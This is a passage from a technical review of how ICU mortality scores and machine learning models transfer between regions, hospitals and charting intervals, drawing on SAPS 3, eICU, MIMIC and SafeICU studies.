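| Australasia | 2,235 | 12.7% | 0.92 (0.85–0.99) |
| North America | 797 | 8.5% | 0.91 (0.78–1.04) |
| Central and Western Europe | 4,712 | 10.8% | 0.84 (0.79–0.90) |

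Northern Europe's ICU death rate was more than twice North America's, but their ratios of observed to predicted deaths were almost equal, so most of the gap apparently came from how ill the patients were. Central and South America had a lower death rate than Northern Europe, but its patients died 30% more often than the score predicted.

The score still ranked patients well in Central and South America, the region with the worst calibration. Its AUROC there was 0.855, slightly higher than the 0.848 for the whole sample.

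These regions are rough groupings. Metnitz and colleagues did not always follow geographic borders when grouping countries, and they warn that the patients studied may not be representative of their regions. Individual countries ranged from 0.68 to 2.05.

### Why equal scores can mean unequal risks

People usually attribute regional differences in the ratio of observed to expected deaths to quality of care, since that ratio is a standard measure of ICU performance. Metnitz and colleagues think South America's high ratio probably reflects limited resources. A score can also hide poor care. Scores that use the worst readings from the first 24 hours give extra points to a patient whom the unit has allowed to deteriorate, which raises the expected deaths and makes the unit look better. SAPS 3 avoids most of this problem by taking its readings around the time of admission, though poor care on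 the ward beforehand can still raise the score.

The score may also miss part of the case mix. Moreno and colleagues mention obesity, alcohol and tobacco, none of which adds points. Such omissions matter because most of the apparent difference in risk between British and American patients, discussed in the previous section, vanished once Wunsch and colleagues compared similar patients.

Discharge practice changes the count of deaths. If the score predicts 25 deaths in a unit and 25 patients die, but four of them die in a nursing home after discharge, the hospital records 21 deaths. The ratio of recorded to predicted deaths is then 0.84, the same as Central and Western Europe's. Decisions to limit life support can also move a death to before or after discharge.

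The way a hospital collects data changes the number of expected deaths. Moreno and colleagues designed the score for readings that staff enter by hand, and they expect it to overestimate mortality where a computer samples the monitors constantly and records every brief extreme. Missing readings lower the prediction, because the score treats them as normal. If nobody measures the acidity of the 72-year-old's blood, the score is 57 and the predicted risk is 29.5%. The score rises to 65 and the risk to 46.2% if someone measures it and a monitor also records a moment when the blood pressure is 68 instead of 72. For this patient, record-keeping changes the prediction about as much as switching from the Western European equation to the South American one. The average effect over a whole unit would be much smaller.

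All four explanations can change the ratio, so the ratio alone cannot show which one is responsible. Telling them apart requires information from outside the score, such as whether each patient had died by a fixed date, in or out of hospital. Metnitz and colleagues had units score 483 patients a second time, and the two sets of values agreed closely for most variables. This makes careless recording less likely, but rescoring would not show that one unit orders more blood tests than another.

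A regional equation does not explain why death rates differ between regions at the same score. It builds the region's higher or lower death rate into the expected deaths, so every region's ratio of observed to expected deaths becomes 1.00. If 48 of 100 patients with a score of 60 die in a South American unit, the regional equation makes the unit look average, while the global one gives it a ratio of 1.35.

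### Later tests and new equations

*Evaluation of simplified acute physiology score 3 performance* (Nassar, Malbouisson and Moreno, 2014) reviewed 28 external validations with 63,261 patients. The AUROC was at least 0.80 in 24 of them. Only 11 found no significant miscalibration, and when SAPS 3 was miscalibrated, it usually predicted too many deaths.

The regional equations didn't help much. Of the 19 studies that tried one, nine found no significant miscalibration, and six of those nine found none with the global equation either. Most studies used a test that compares predicted and actual deaths in about ten risk groups. The test is less likely to detect small errors in small samples, so passing it in a study of a few hundred patients is weak evidence of good calibration. The largest study, with 28,357 Italian patients, found a ratio of observed to predicted deaths of 0.73 with both the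 global and the Southern European equations.

In five studies, researchers fitted a new equation to their own patients, and all five equations passed. This is to be expected, because an equation usually fits the population it was derived from.

Brazil has the longest series of large tests of SAPS 3. In 2002, Central and South America had the highest ratio of observed to predicted deaths of any region. By 2013, according to *External validation of SAPS 3 and MPM 0-III scores in 48,816 patients*, 16.5% of patients in 72 Brazilian ICUs died in hospital. The global equation predicted 16.4%, while the equation for Central and South America, which was meant to fit the region better, predicted 21.7%.

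The global equation later began to drift as well. Soares, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version*, studied 262,198 patients admitted to 169 Brazilian and eight Uruguayan ICUs in 2022 and 2023. Hospital mortality was 16.4%, while the global equation predicted 19.0%, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.86. More than half the patients had no reading for blood acidity or bilirubin. If some of the missing readings would have been abnormal, complete data would have raised the predictions further.

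Care may have improved since 2002, but the two sets of hospitals also differ. Nearly two thirds of the units in the 2026 study are in private hospitals, and the 2002 region included other countries.

Soares and colleagues tested a replacement equation from a Brazilian registry of 1.3 million patients:

logit = −20.9447 + 4.8942 · ln(score + 1)

The new equation brought the ratio to 0.98. The AUROC stayed at 0.841 because the order of the scores did not change. A patient with a score of 60 now has a predicted risk of 30.5%, compared with 47.9% under the 2005 equation for Central and South America.

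The test may not be fully independent, because some patients could be in both datasets. Both come from the same software company's system, and according to the Soares and colleagues supplement, the data behind the new equation run from January 2023 through March 2024. Recalibration also prevents hospitals that adopt the new equation from comparing their ratios with those of hospitals that use the old one.

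Results from one 12-bed unit in Mexico City were similar. *External Validation of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score-3* (López-Marquez, Álvarez-Maldonado and Cerón-Díaz, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.801 for 5,033 patients. The global equation predicted 1,560 deaths and 1,211 occurred, an observed-to-predicted ratio of 0.78. The paper's calibration table seems to understate this overprediction. Its predicted deaths add up to 1,211, the same as the observed total, which suggests that the software had already refitted the predictions.

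### A score from three countries and a model for older COVID-19 patients

GOSSIS-1, the Global Open Source Severity of Illness Score that Raffa and colleagues published in 2022, was another attempt at a worldwide score. According to *Raising awareness of potential biases in medical machine learning*, its developers combined more than 200,000 American admissions from eICU with more than 60,000 from Australia and New Zealand. The models performed well and were well calibrated, but nobody had yet thoroughly studied possible biases in the data.

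All three countries are rich. *The case for an international severity of illness scoring system* argues that neither GOSSIS nor the regional versions of older scores account for measurements that poorer hospitals cannot make. It favours testing scores that use only a few basic variables, but accepts that an international score would probably perform worse in any one country than a score calibrated there.

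One model still ranked patients well by risk of death when tested on other continents. Mamandipoor, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 machine learning model predicts outcomes in older patients*, trained a model on 2,858 Europeans aged 70 or over who were in intensive care with COVID-19. It predicted death in the ICU with an AUROC of 0.89 among 616 patients in Asia, Africa and the Americas. A version trained without French patients reached only 0.82 when tested on them.

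One likely reason the European model did better outside Europe is that its inputs include treatments given during the stay, some of them weeks after admission. Among the European patients, 62% of those who survived the ICU and 89% of those who died there received mechanical ventilation, compared with 24% and 82% elsewhere. Ventilation alone, used as a yes-or-no predictor, would have an AUROC of about 0.63 in Europe and 0.79 elsewhere. A doctor would not know about most of these later treatments on the first day, so the result is weak evidence of how well an admission score would work in another region.

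The 616 patients also came from 20 countries, about 31 per country on average, which is too few to tell whether the model failed in any one of them.

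## Measurement and coding in four regions of the United States

SAPS 3 treated North America as a single region, with only 797 patients. The eICU database has enough hospitals to compare regions within the United States. King, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *A Domain Incremental Continual Learning Benchmark for ICU Time Series Model Transportability*, grouped its hospitals into the South, Midwest, West and Northeast and compared each region with MIMIC-III, the older Boston database. They wanted to know whether a small hospital could use a model trained at a large one, so they first compared what the hospitals record.

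Pollard and colleagues count 70 hospitals and 65,950 stays in the Midwest but only 13 hospitals and 14,429 stays in the Northeast, so the practices of one or two large hospitals could shift the Northeast's average.

### How often staff record each measurement

King and colleagues took 17 measurements and computed an hourly rate for each:

F = (1/n) Σ cᵢ / tᵢ

Here n is the number of stays, cᵢ is the number of readings during stay i, and tᵢ is the length of that stay in hours. A stay with 12 readings in 24 hours contributes 0.5, and a stay with none contributes 0. The table shows nine of the 17.

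| Readings per hour | MIMIC-III | Midwest | South | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 1.59 | 1.07 |
| Oxygen saturation | 1.13 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.10 (as printed) | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 1.06 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| Temperature | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale, total | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
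| Blood pH | 0.098 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| Inspired oxygen | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| Capillary refill | 0.003 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.120 |

The Glasgow Coma Scale rates consciousness by how a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. Staff in the Northeast entered a score roughly every two hours, those in the South every four or five, and those in the Midwest and West about every nine. (MIMIC-III's rate is 0.16 for the total and 0.11 to 0.12 for the three parts.) King and colleagues think this is because doctors and nurses in the Northeast assess patients more often. It could also be because they record the results more often, and these data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

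The South's rate for systolic blood pressure is probably a misprint. A blood pressure reading gives the systolic and diastolic values together, and everywhere else the two rates agree to within 0.001. The printed figures for the South are 0.0966 and 0.9663, the same digits with the decimal point moved.

Most of these rates seem to come from nurses' charts. eICU also stores heart rates directly from the bedside monitors every five minutes, or 12 times an hour, and no region's rate is close to that. Charting by nurses would explain why the West has twice as many heart rate values per hour as oxygen saturation values, although a monitor normally displays both continuously.

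Blood pH has the widest gap in measurement rates, with Boston's rate four to five times that of any eICU region, probably because Boston's doctors order the test more often. Doctors usually measure pH in arterial blood, most often from patients on ventilators. Boston does ventilate more patients, but its share in the comparison by Xu and colleagues was only about 1.3 times eICU's. Lost laboratory results are not an obvious explanation either. Pollard and colleagues report that 96% of eICU hospitals have laboratory data for at least 80% of their stays, though these data may not include blood gases.

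The gap in inspired oxygen, the share of oxygen in the air a patient breathes, looks less trustworthy. eICU keeps ventilator settings in a separate table. King and colleagues partly followed the processing in *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2020), which took its variables from the tables for patients, laboratory results, nurses' charts and diagnoses. If King and colleagues used the same tables, they missed most of the ventilator readings. The rates give some support to this, because in three of the four regions inspired oxygen is recorded about as often as blood pH, as expected if it was recorded only with blood gas results.

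For a model, a missing reading has the same effect whether nobody took it or nobody stored it. Where a patient has no earlier reading, King and colleagues fill the gap with a standard normal value. A model that learned from Boston's frequent pH readings would find, in the Midwest, many patients with a normal pH that nobody had measured. (The effect of the recording interval itself is a matter for the next section.)

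### Billing codes and bedside problem lists

The labels differ far more than the measurements. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise which of 25 conditions a patient has. The table gives the share of patients with each label.

| Condition | MIMIC-III | Midwest | South | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential hypertension | 41.9% | 7.7% | 18.5% | 15.9% | 20.1% |
| Coronary atherosclerosis | 32.3% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 3.8% |
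| Lipid disorders | 29.0% | 0.8% | 6.0% | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Diabetes without complications | 19.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Acute renal failure | 21.4% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% |
| Respiratory failure | 18.1% | 17.4% | 21.1% | 21.8% | 29.6% |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 7.4% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

Uncomplicated diabetes is recorded 60 times as often in Boston's patients as in the Midwest's, which cannot reflect a real difference in how common it is. Boston's share of heart surgery patients is about twice eICU's, which would raise its share of coronary disease, but the gap in coronary disease is at least sevenfold.

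Both databases use codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), but their labels come from different kinds of record. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, the MIMIC-III benchmark that King and colleagues extended, groups billing and diagnostic codes into 25 conditions. Hospital staff assigned these codes after discharge by reviewing the clinical notes, according to *Compact machine learning model for the accurate prediction of first 24-hour survival*. A reviewer who reads the whole file will find a long-standing diagnosis of high blood pressure and code it.

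In eICU, the codes come from a list of active problems that staff choose from menus during the stay. Pollard and colleagues note that a detailed past history is uncommon. Some entries have no ICD code. If a doctor picks "diabetes mellitus" without specifying the type, the code stays blank, and a program that searches for codes will classify the patient as not having diabetes.

If this explanation is right, the databases should agree on how common emergencies are and differ on background illnesses, as they do in the table. Staff list respiratory failure and strokes because they are treating them. The same pattern appears within diabetes. In Sheikhalishahi and colleagues' eICU sample, 4.7% of patients had diabetes with complications and 0.6% had it without, whereas in Boston diabetes without complications is twice as common as diabetes with them. About 3% of eICU admissions are for diabetic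 ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication, so much of the diabetes coded in eICU is probably the reason for admission.

Missing problem lists add to the gap. In about 50 of the 208 hospitals, fewer than 80% of stays have any entry in the problem list. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues counted conditions only among patients with a recorded diagnosis (49,299 of 73,718) and found hypertension in 20.3% of them. The four regional figures from King and colleagues, weighted by number of stays, average about 14%. Counting the remaining third of Sheikhalishahi's patients as free of hypertension would lower 20.3% to 13.6%, close to that average. Other conditions fit this explanation less well, so missing lists may be only part of the reason.

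Suppose that a share r of the patients with a condition get an entry, whatever their readings. Then

P(entry | x) = r · P(condition | x)

If hypertension were as common in the Midwest as in Boston, r would be 7.7 / 41.9 = 0.18. A model trained in Boston would then predict far too many cases in the Midwest, but it would still rank patients correctly, and multiplying its predictions by r would correct them. The real problem is probably worse, because staff are more likely to list high blood pressure when it affects that day's treatment, which makes r depend on the readings. This difference in recording is a concept shift, even if the patients and their illnesses are identical in both regions.

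### Deaths among patients who stayed two days

Mortality gives a cleaner comparison because it doesn't depend on which menu option someone chose. Among patients still in the unit after 48 hours, 8.5% died in hospital in the Midwest, 11.5% in the South, 13.6% in the Northeast and 14.4% in the West. The figure in MIMIC-III is 13.2%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) reports nearly the same spread in a similar sample from eICU, from 9.4% in the Midwest to 14.4% in the West. With 10,985 patients in the Midwest group and 4,527 in the West group, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

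Selection is a likelier explanation. The West supplies 23% of eICU's stays but only 15% of the patients in Zhang and colleagues' sample, because about 10% of Western stays passed the filters, compared with 17% to 18% in the other three regions. The filters require a first stay of at least two days and enough records. King and colleagues' Western patients also had much longer remaining stays on average (168 hours, against 105 to 113 elsewhere). The Western sample may therefore contain a larger share of very ill patients than the region's ICUs do.

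### Training in Boston, then in a region

To test transfer, King and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network (a model that processes a stay hour by hour) on MIMIC-III, then continued training it on one eICU region. The tasks were to predict the 25 conditions, death in hospital from the first 48 hours of the stay, death within the next 24 hours, and the remaining length of stay.

A network trained on new data can lose what it learned from earlier data, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. The benchmark tests two standard remedies.

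**Replay** keeps a small store of patients from the first site and mixes them into the later training. With L_curr as the prediction error on the new site's patients and L_rep as the error on the stored ones, the network minimises

L = (1/s) · L_curr + (1 − 1/s) · L_rep

where s is the number of sites so far. With two sites, each part counts for half. The store held 500 patients for the mortality and condition tasks. Because every new patient comes with a stored one, the network sees the same 500 again and again, and it can memorise them. King and colleagues therefore tried a version that uses each stored patient at most once per pass through the data. (It also swaps the two weights, but with two sites both are one half, so the swap changes nothing here.)

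**Elastic weight consolidation** works on the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It penalises changes to those that mattered at the first site:

L = L_curr + λ · Σ ½ · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after training in Boston, θᵢ is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance as the average squared slope of the error on the stored patients with respect to that parameter. If λ = 6 and two parameters each move by 0.5, one with an F of 4 adds 6 × ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 3 to the penalty. One with an F of 0.01 adds only 0.0075, so training can change it almost freely.

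The results below are AUROCs. "Combined" means elastic weight consolidation together with the modified replay.

| Task and method | South | Midwest | West | Northeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital: no remedy | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.855 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.863 |
| Replay | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.874 |
| Combined | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.860 | 0.877 |
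| 25 conditions: no remedy | 0.662 | 0.661 | 0.669 | 0.677 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.662 | 0.658 | 0.679 | 0.679 |
| Replay | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.725 | 0.718 |
| Combined | 0.744 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.722 |

Most of the improvement comes from replay, and consolidation alone adds little. Results on the two hourly tasks are mixed. For predicting death within 24 hours in the Northeast, plain retraining (0.864) did better than the combined method (0.850).

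Each of these numbers is the average of two scores, one on Boston's patients and one on the region's, both taken after the network has trained on the region. They therefore measure how much the network forgot about Boston while learning about the South. They don't show how much performance a Boston model loses when first used in a Southern hospital, before retraining. King and colleagues ran that test, but their results table gives only the averages after retraining.

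The averages allow rough estimates of the separate scores for Boston and the South. On the mortality task, the network scored 0.836 in Boston before it was trained on data from any of the four regions. If it did no better there after training on the South, its score on Southern patients must have been at least 2 × 0.848 − 0.836 = 0.860. For the 25 conditions, the Boston score started at 0.763. If the combined method preserved it, the South's score was about 0.725. Unless plain retraining did worse than that in the South, its Boston score had fallen to about 0.60. The conditions task, whose labels depend on local coding, is also the one with heavy forgetting, as one would expect if the network had to replace Boston's meaning of "hypertension" with another.

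A hospital in the South needs to know whether the transferred model beats a local one, a comparison the benchmark doesn't include. It has little reason to care whether the model still works in Boston. That kind of forgetting matters more to a company that wants to maintain one model for many sites. Replay also requires the first hospital to hand over patient records, which privacy rules often prevent. King and colleagues list this as a limitation of all their methods, although for elastic weight consolidation the first hospital could in principle compute the F values itself and send only those.

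### Small losses between eICU hospitals

Several studies within eICU measured how models perform when first used at a new hospital, and most found that mortality models lose little performance on average. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, split 46 hospitals in half and trained a logistic regression on one half. Its cross-validated AUROC was 0.854 on the training hospitals. Its AUROCs at the unseen hospitals varied around that value and were mostly slightly lower.

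AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. In a hospital with 500 patients and 40 deaths, chance alone can move an AUROC of 0.85 by almost 0.08 in either direction, which could explain most of the range above 0.85 but not the low of 0.688. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, more widely than the differences between regions would suggest, so a hospital can infer rather little about its own position from its region's average.

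Johnson and colleagues also compared the transferred model with a local one at the largest unseen hospital. The transferred model scored 0.849, while the local model scored 0.614 when trained on 200 patients and 0.796 when trained on 2,400. Two other hospitals showed the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues found no regional loss when they trained a model on patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested it on patients from the South, who had the most distinct demographics. This pooled model had an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.852 for a model trained only on Southern patients. Adding Southern patients to the pooled training data made almost no difference (0.878). They concluded that the South probably isn't different enough to test methods for coping with distribution shift. The pooled model failed only when they added an artificial input that closely tracked death in the training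 regions but had the opposite relationship with death in the South. Its AUROC then dropped to 0.305, worse than guessing.

In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, Spathis and Hyland (2022) searched for hospitals where models perform poorly instead of assuming that a region would be difficult. They left out each of 127 hospitals in turn, trained on the rest, and ranked the hospitals by how far the score fell. They then tested three models on 12 of the worst hospitals. A model trained on other hospitals and one trained only on those 12 both scored 0.71, and one trained on all the hospitals scored 0.72.

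The scores are low for every model, so these patients seem hard to predict whichever hospitals supply the training data. But the evidence is weak. The confidence intervals run from about 0.63 to 0.79, and nearly all the candidates were hospitals with 100 to 400 patients, some of which probably ranked badly by chance. The local model also learned from 1,525 patients and the outside model from 17,962. When Spathis and Hyland cut the other training sets to the same size, the three models still scored alike (0.67 to 0.69). They suggest that the processing of eICU's data may have smoothed out differences between hospitals, or that the risk of death for given readings may not vary much between them.

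Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) report a less reassuring result in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They trained each model on 1,631 patients from one of the ten largest hospitals and tested it at the others. The median change in AUROC was −0.018, but a quarter of the transfers lost more than 0.065. When they trained models on 5,000 patients from a whole region and tested them in other regions, the median change was −0.001. Pooling hospitals probably helped, but so would tripling the training data, and the design doesn't separate the two effects. The regional models still missed deaths at different rates in minority and majority patients, with a median gap of four percentage points, which an average AUROC doesn't show.

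Singh and colleagues also found that the data differed between every pair of hospitals and every pair of regions, but the size of the difference barely predicted the loss in performance. This is a reason for caution about King and colleagues' tables. The Northeast's frequent coma scores show that its data differ, but not that a mortality model will fail there.

All of these hospitals belong to one telehealth programme and share its software, so models probably transfer between them more easily than between most hospitals. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* (2026) reports AUROC losses of roughly 0.06 to 0.115 for mortality models moved between MIMIC-IV and a separate hospital. A later section covers transfer between countries, where the records differ even more.

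### Dividing a loss among its causes

When a model performs worse at a new site, several things have usually changed at once. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) developed a way to divide the drop in performance among these changes. Their method uses a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, to break the data into pieces, such as the distribution of age and the distribution of vital signs among people of a given age. Each piece can change from the old site's version to the new site's while the others stay fixed.

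Nobody has patients from a hospital where only the age mix has changed, so the method reweights patients from the old site. If people over 80 make up 5% of patients at the old site and 20% at the new one, each old-site patient over 80 counts four times, and each younger patient counts slightly less than once. The model's error on the reweighted patients is the error it would have if only the age mix had changed.

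The effect of a change can depend on what else has changed already, so the method averages over every order. Write v for the rise in error when a given set of pieces changes. With two pieces, age and vital signs,

share of age = ½ · [v(age) + v(both) − v(vital signs)]

If changing age alone raises the error by 0.008, changing vital signs alone raises it by 0.020, and changing both raises it by 0.036, then age adds 0.008 when changed first and 0.036 − 0.020 = 0.016 when changed second. Its share is the average of the two, 0.012. The same calculation gives vital signs 0.024. The shares always add up to the total. They are called Shapley values, after the game theorist who devised them for dividing a joint profit among partners.

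Zhang, Singh and colleagues applied this to a mortality model trained on four Midwestern hospitals and tested on 250 patients from four Southern ones. The earlier study by Zhang and colleagues had found very little loss between regions, so they created a loss by removing many of the older patients from the Midwestern training data. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). It rose by 0.0366 in the South, and they attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to age. Putting older patients back into the training data shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

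The method found the shift that the researchers had deliberately introduced, which is encouraging, but there is no such check on the other 70%, which it attributed to changes such as different vital signs at a given age. Those figures depend on the causal graph that the researchers assumed and on every relevant variable having been recorded. The weighting also requires the old site to have had patients of every kind seen at the new one.

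A hospital would rather know how much performance a model will lose before adopting it, when the hospital has no outcomes of its own to check. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate this loss from the new site's inputs alone. They use the same kind of reweighting and add a second weight for outcomes seen only in some patients, such as a diagnosis that requires a test. A tested patient counts double if similar patients get the test half the time. On eICU data, their estimates came closer to the true error than methods that correct for only one of the two problems. But they assume a pure covariate shift, which is plausible for death between eICU hospitals. The assumption fails for a label like hypertension, which a reviewer in Boston adds after discharge and a nurse in the Midwest may never enter.

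## Monitoring intervals and a children's unit in New Delhi

Bedside monitors measure heart rate continuously, but hospitals store it at intervals that range from 15 seconds to two or three hours. A model trained on readings from one end of this range may fail at the other, even if the patients are alike.

### Why the interval differs

Part of the difference comes from equipment. Some units connect their monitors to the record system, and in others nurses copy the numbers by hand. Skyttberg, Chen and Koch (2018), in *Man vs machine in emergency medicine*, compared the two methods on 200 measurements. A reading reached the record after 0.6 minutes when documented automatically and 7.7 minutes when documented by hand.

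Staff time and local charting rules also affect how often vital signs are recorded. *Severely deranged vital signs as triggers for acute treatment modifications* describes an ICU in a low-income country where nurses wrote vital signs on paper charts every hour, but only every two or three hours for some patients. A database may also leave out what the monitors measured. According to PhysioNet, the Chinese children's database PICdb holds readings that nurses checked and five-minute values from surgery, but no minute-by-minute signals from the ICU monitors.

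The interval can even differ within one database. Besides the monitors' five-minute readings, eICU has a table of nurses' entries, typically an hour apart. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Data Stream and Hospital-Level Variation in Intensive Care Unit Vital-Sign Record Density*, counted the heart rates stored in each patient's first 24 hours. Across 117,572 stays with both kinds of record, the two counts were almost unrelated (correlation 0.024). Mikkelsen then compared eICU with MIMIC-IV, where nurses chart the readings. The database a patient came from explained 96% of the variation in counts when the eICU figures came from monitors, but under 3% when they came from nurses. A researcher who compares monitor readings with nurses' entries could mistake a difference in recording for a difference in care.

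Hospitals differ in how often they chart heart rates, even when only nurses' entries are counted. Among 60 eICU hospitals, differences between hospitals explained about 35% of the variation in the number of heart rates charted, and the type of unit within the hospital explained only 4%. Mikkelsen first excluded eight hospitals where the typical patient had fewer than 12 heart rates in a day, because they had probably sent only part of their charts to the database.

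### What a change of interval does to a model

Suppose a patient's heart rate, read every five minutes for an hour, is 96, 97, 97, 98, 100, 103, 107, 112, 118, 124, 131 and 138. A model that receives every reading can use the rise of 42 beats per minute. If the hospital stores only the hourly median, the model receives 105. If a nurse charts only at the end of the hour, the model receives 138.

Twelve readings cover one hour at five-minute intervals and twelve hours at hourly intervals. A model that uses the order of the readings but not their times would treat a slow overnight rise as a sudden one.

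For outcomes that develop over days, more frequent data may add little. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) found that adding hourly data to 24-hour summaries only slightly improved predictions in PICdb. *ReTAMamba* (2026), which tested a model on MIMIC-IV, eICU and a third dataset, got its best results by combining summaries over one, two and four hours, and adding eight-hour summaries brought no further gain. But both papers used the same intervals for training and testing, so their results don't show what happens when the intervals differ.

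### SafeICU and the test of coarser data

In *Generalizing intensive care AI across time scales in resource-limited settings*, Devadiga, Singh and colleagues tested whether a model trained on frequent readings would still work in hospitals that record less often. Their data come from SafeICU, the database of an eight-bed children's ICU at the All India Institute of Medical Sciences in New Delhi, where monitors store vital signs every 15 seconds. They used 984 stays by 621 children between 2015 and 2024, a total of 144,271 patient-hours.

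The model first learns from the signals alone, without any information about outcomes. The training has four steps:

1. Take the median of each vital sign over every five minutes. The four signals are heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and arterial blood pressure, and each has its own model.
2. Group the values into clusters and replace each value with the number of its cluster, called a *token*. If the cluster centres were 90, 100, 110 and 120, the heart rates 92, 97, 108 and 118 would become tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4.
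3. Hide 15% of the tokens at random.
4. Train a transformer, a neural network that relates every item in a sequence to the others, to guess the hidden tokens. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8, its error is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. At a probability of 0.1 the error is 2.30.

Devadiga and colleagues tested the model on less frequent data, without retraining it, by taking medians over 10, 15, 30 and 60 minutes. With hourly heart rates, it predicted 58% of hidden tokens correctly, compared with 53% for a model trained on hourly data. At 30 minutes the figures were 63% and 61%. The advantage may come simply from the amount of training data, because an hour of monitoring gives twelve five-minute values but only one hourly value.

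The model trained on children predicted 87% of tokens correctly for adults in eICU at five minutes and 67% at 60 minutes, about as well as a model trained on adults. A model trained on adults from MIMIC-III and eICU transferred less well to the children, predicting 74% of tokens correctly at five minutes and 50% at 60 minutes.

The researchers tested whether the model could help predict shock, a dangerous failure of blood flow, eight hours ahead. They converted each child's signals into the model's internal summaries, added age and sex, and trained a standard classifier on the result. In cross-validation on data at five-minute intervals, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.87 and an AUPRC of 0.92. Without retraining, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 on data at intervals of 10 to 60 minutes.

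For adults, the AUROC fell from 0.89 at five minutes to 0.78 at 60 minutes. The adult shock predictions used a model trained on adults, so they did not test transfer from children to adults. The adult cross-validation results are identical to the children's, including the spread (0.86 to 0.88 for the AUROC and 0.91 to 0.93 for the AUPRC). Such a match is unlikely between two very different groups, and one set of figures may be a copying error.

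### How much the shock result proves

Devadiga and colleagues define shock by the *shock index*, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure. The threshold is 0.7 for adults. For children, it falls with age, from 2.3 in the first three months to 0.77 after age 12. An adult with a heart rate of 85 and a systolic pressure of 120 has an index of 0.71 and counts as in shock, although both readings are normal. A doctor would therefore judge that many patients with this label are not in shock.

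The label is also calculated from two of the model's inputs, heart rate and arterial pressure. The researchers excluded patients who were already in shock during the observation period, so the model cannot succeed just by detecting existing shock. But a patient whose shock index is 0.68 now is more likely to cross 0.7 later than one whose index is 0.50. The obvious baseline would rank patients by their current shock index. The paper compares four classifiers, but all of them use the model's summaries, so it is unclear how much the pretraining adds.

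It is also unclear how much of the drop to 0.78 comes from the change of interval. Hourly data contain less information, so a classifier trained on them might do no better. The researchers made this comparison for guessing tokens but not for predicting shock.

Medians only approximate what nurses chart. *Exploring the clinical relevance of vital signs statistical calculations* compared 1,025 heart rates that nurses recorded with the automatic hourly median. The average difference was only 0.05 beats per minute, which supports the method, but individual differences mostly ranged from −8.5 to 8.6. For an adult with a heart rate of 84 and a systolic pressure of 120, errors in that range would give a shock index between 0.63 and 0.77, on either side of the threshold. The differences in breathing rate varied much more, typically from −16.6 to 14.5 breaths per minute.

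Simulated charts also lack the long gaps in real ones. Devadiga and colleagues removed stays with more than half their readings missing and filled the remaining gaps with a *Kalman smoother*, which estimates missing values from the readings before and after each gap. A bedside system would not have the later readings yet.

The most serious limit is that the shock test may not represent the hospitals the model is meant for. It excluded patients without an arterial catheter, a tube in an artery that measures blood pressure continuously. A ward where nurses chart vital signs by hand may have few of these catheters. The New Delhi unit is in a lower-income country, but its monitoring is much closer to that of a well-equipped ICU than to that of a ward with paper charts.

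The sample is also small. The researchers set aside 124 children to test the pretrained model. If the shock test used a similar number, about half of them with shock, chance alone could move an AUROC of 0.87 by about 0.06 in either direction.

### When the timing of a test carries information

Staff measure sicker patients more often, and thinning every patient's readings equally does not account for this. How much the timing of a test reveals about a patient depends on local practice, as with the lactate flags described earlier.

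Suppose 10% of patients die at each of two hospitals. At the first, doctors repeat a lactate test within six hours for 60% of the patients who will die and 15% of those who will survive. Among patients with a repeat test, the risk of death is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.135) = 31%. Among those without one, it is 5%. At the second hospital, doctors must repeat the test for everyone. A model that learned only from the timing of tests at the first hospital would give every patient at the second a 31% risk, although only 10% die.

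Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, call this a *clinical presence shift*. The patients and their illnesses stay the same, but staff change what they measure and when. In the first section's terms, this looks like covariate shift and concept shift together, because both the recorded inputs and the risk associated with them change.

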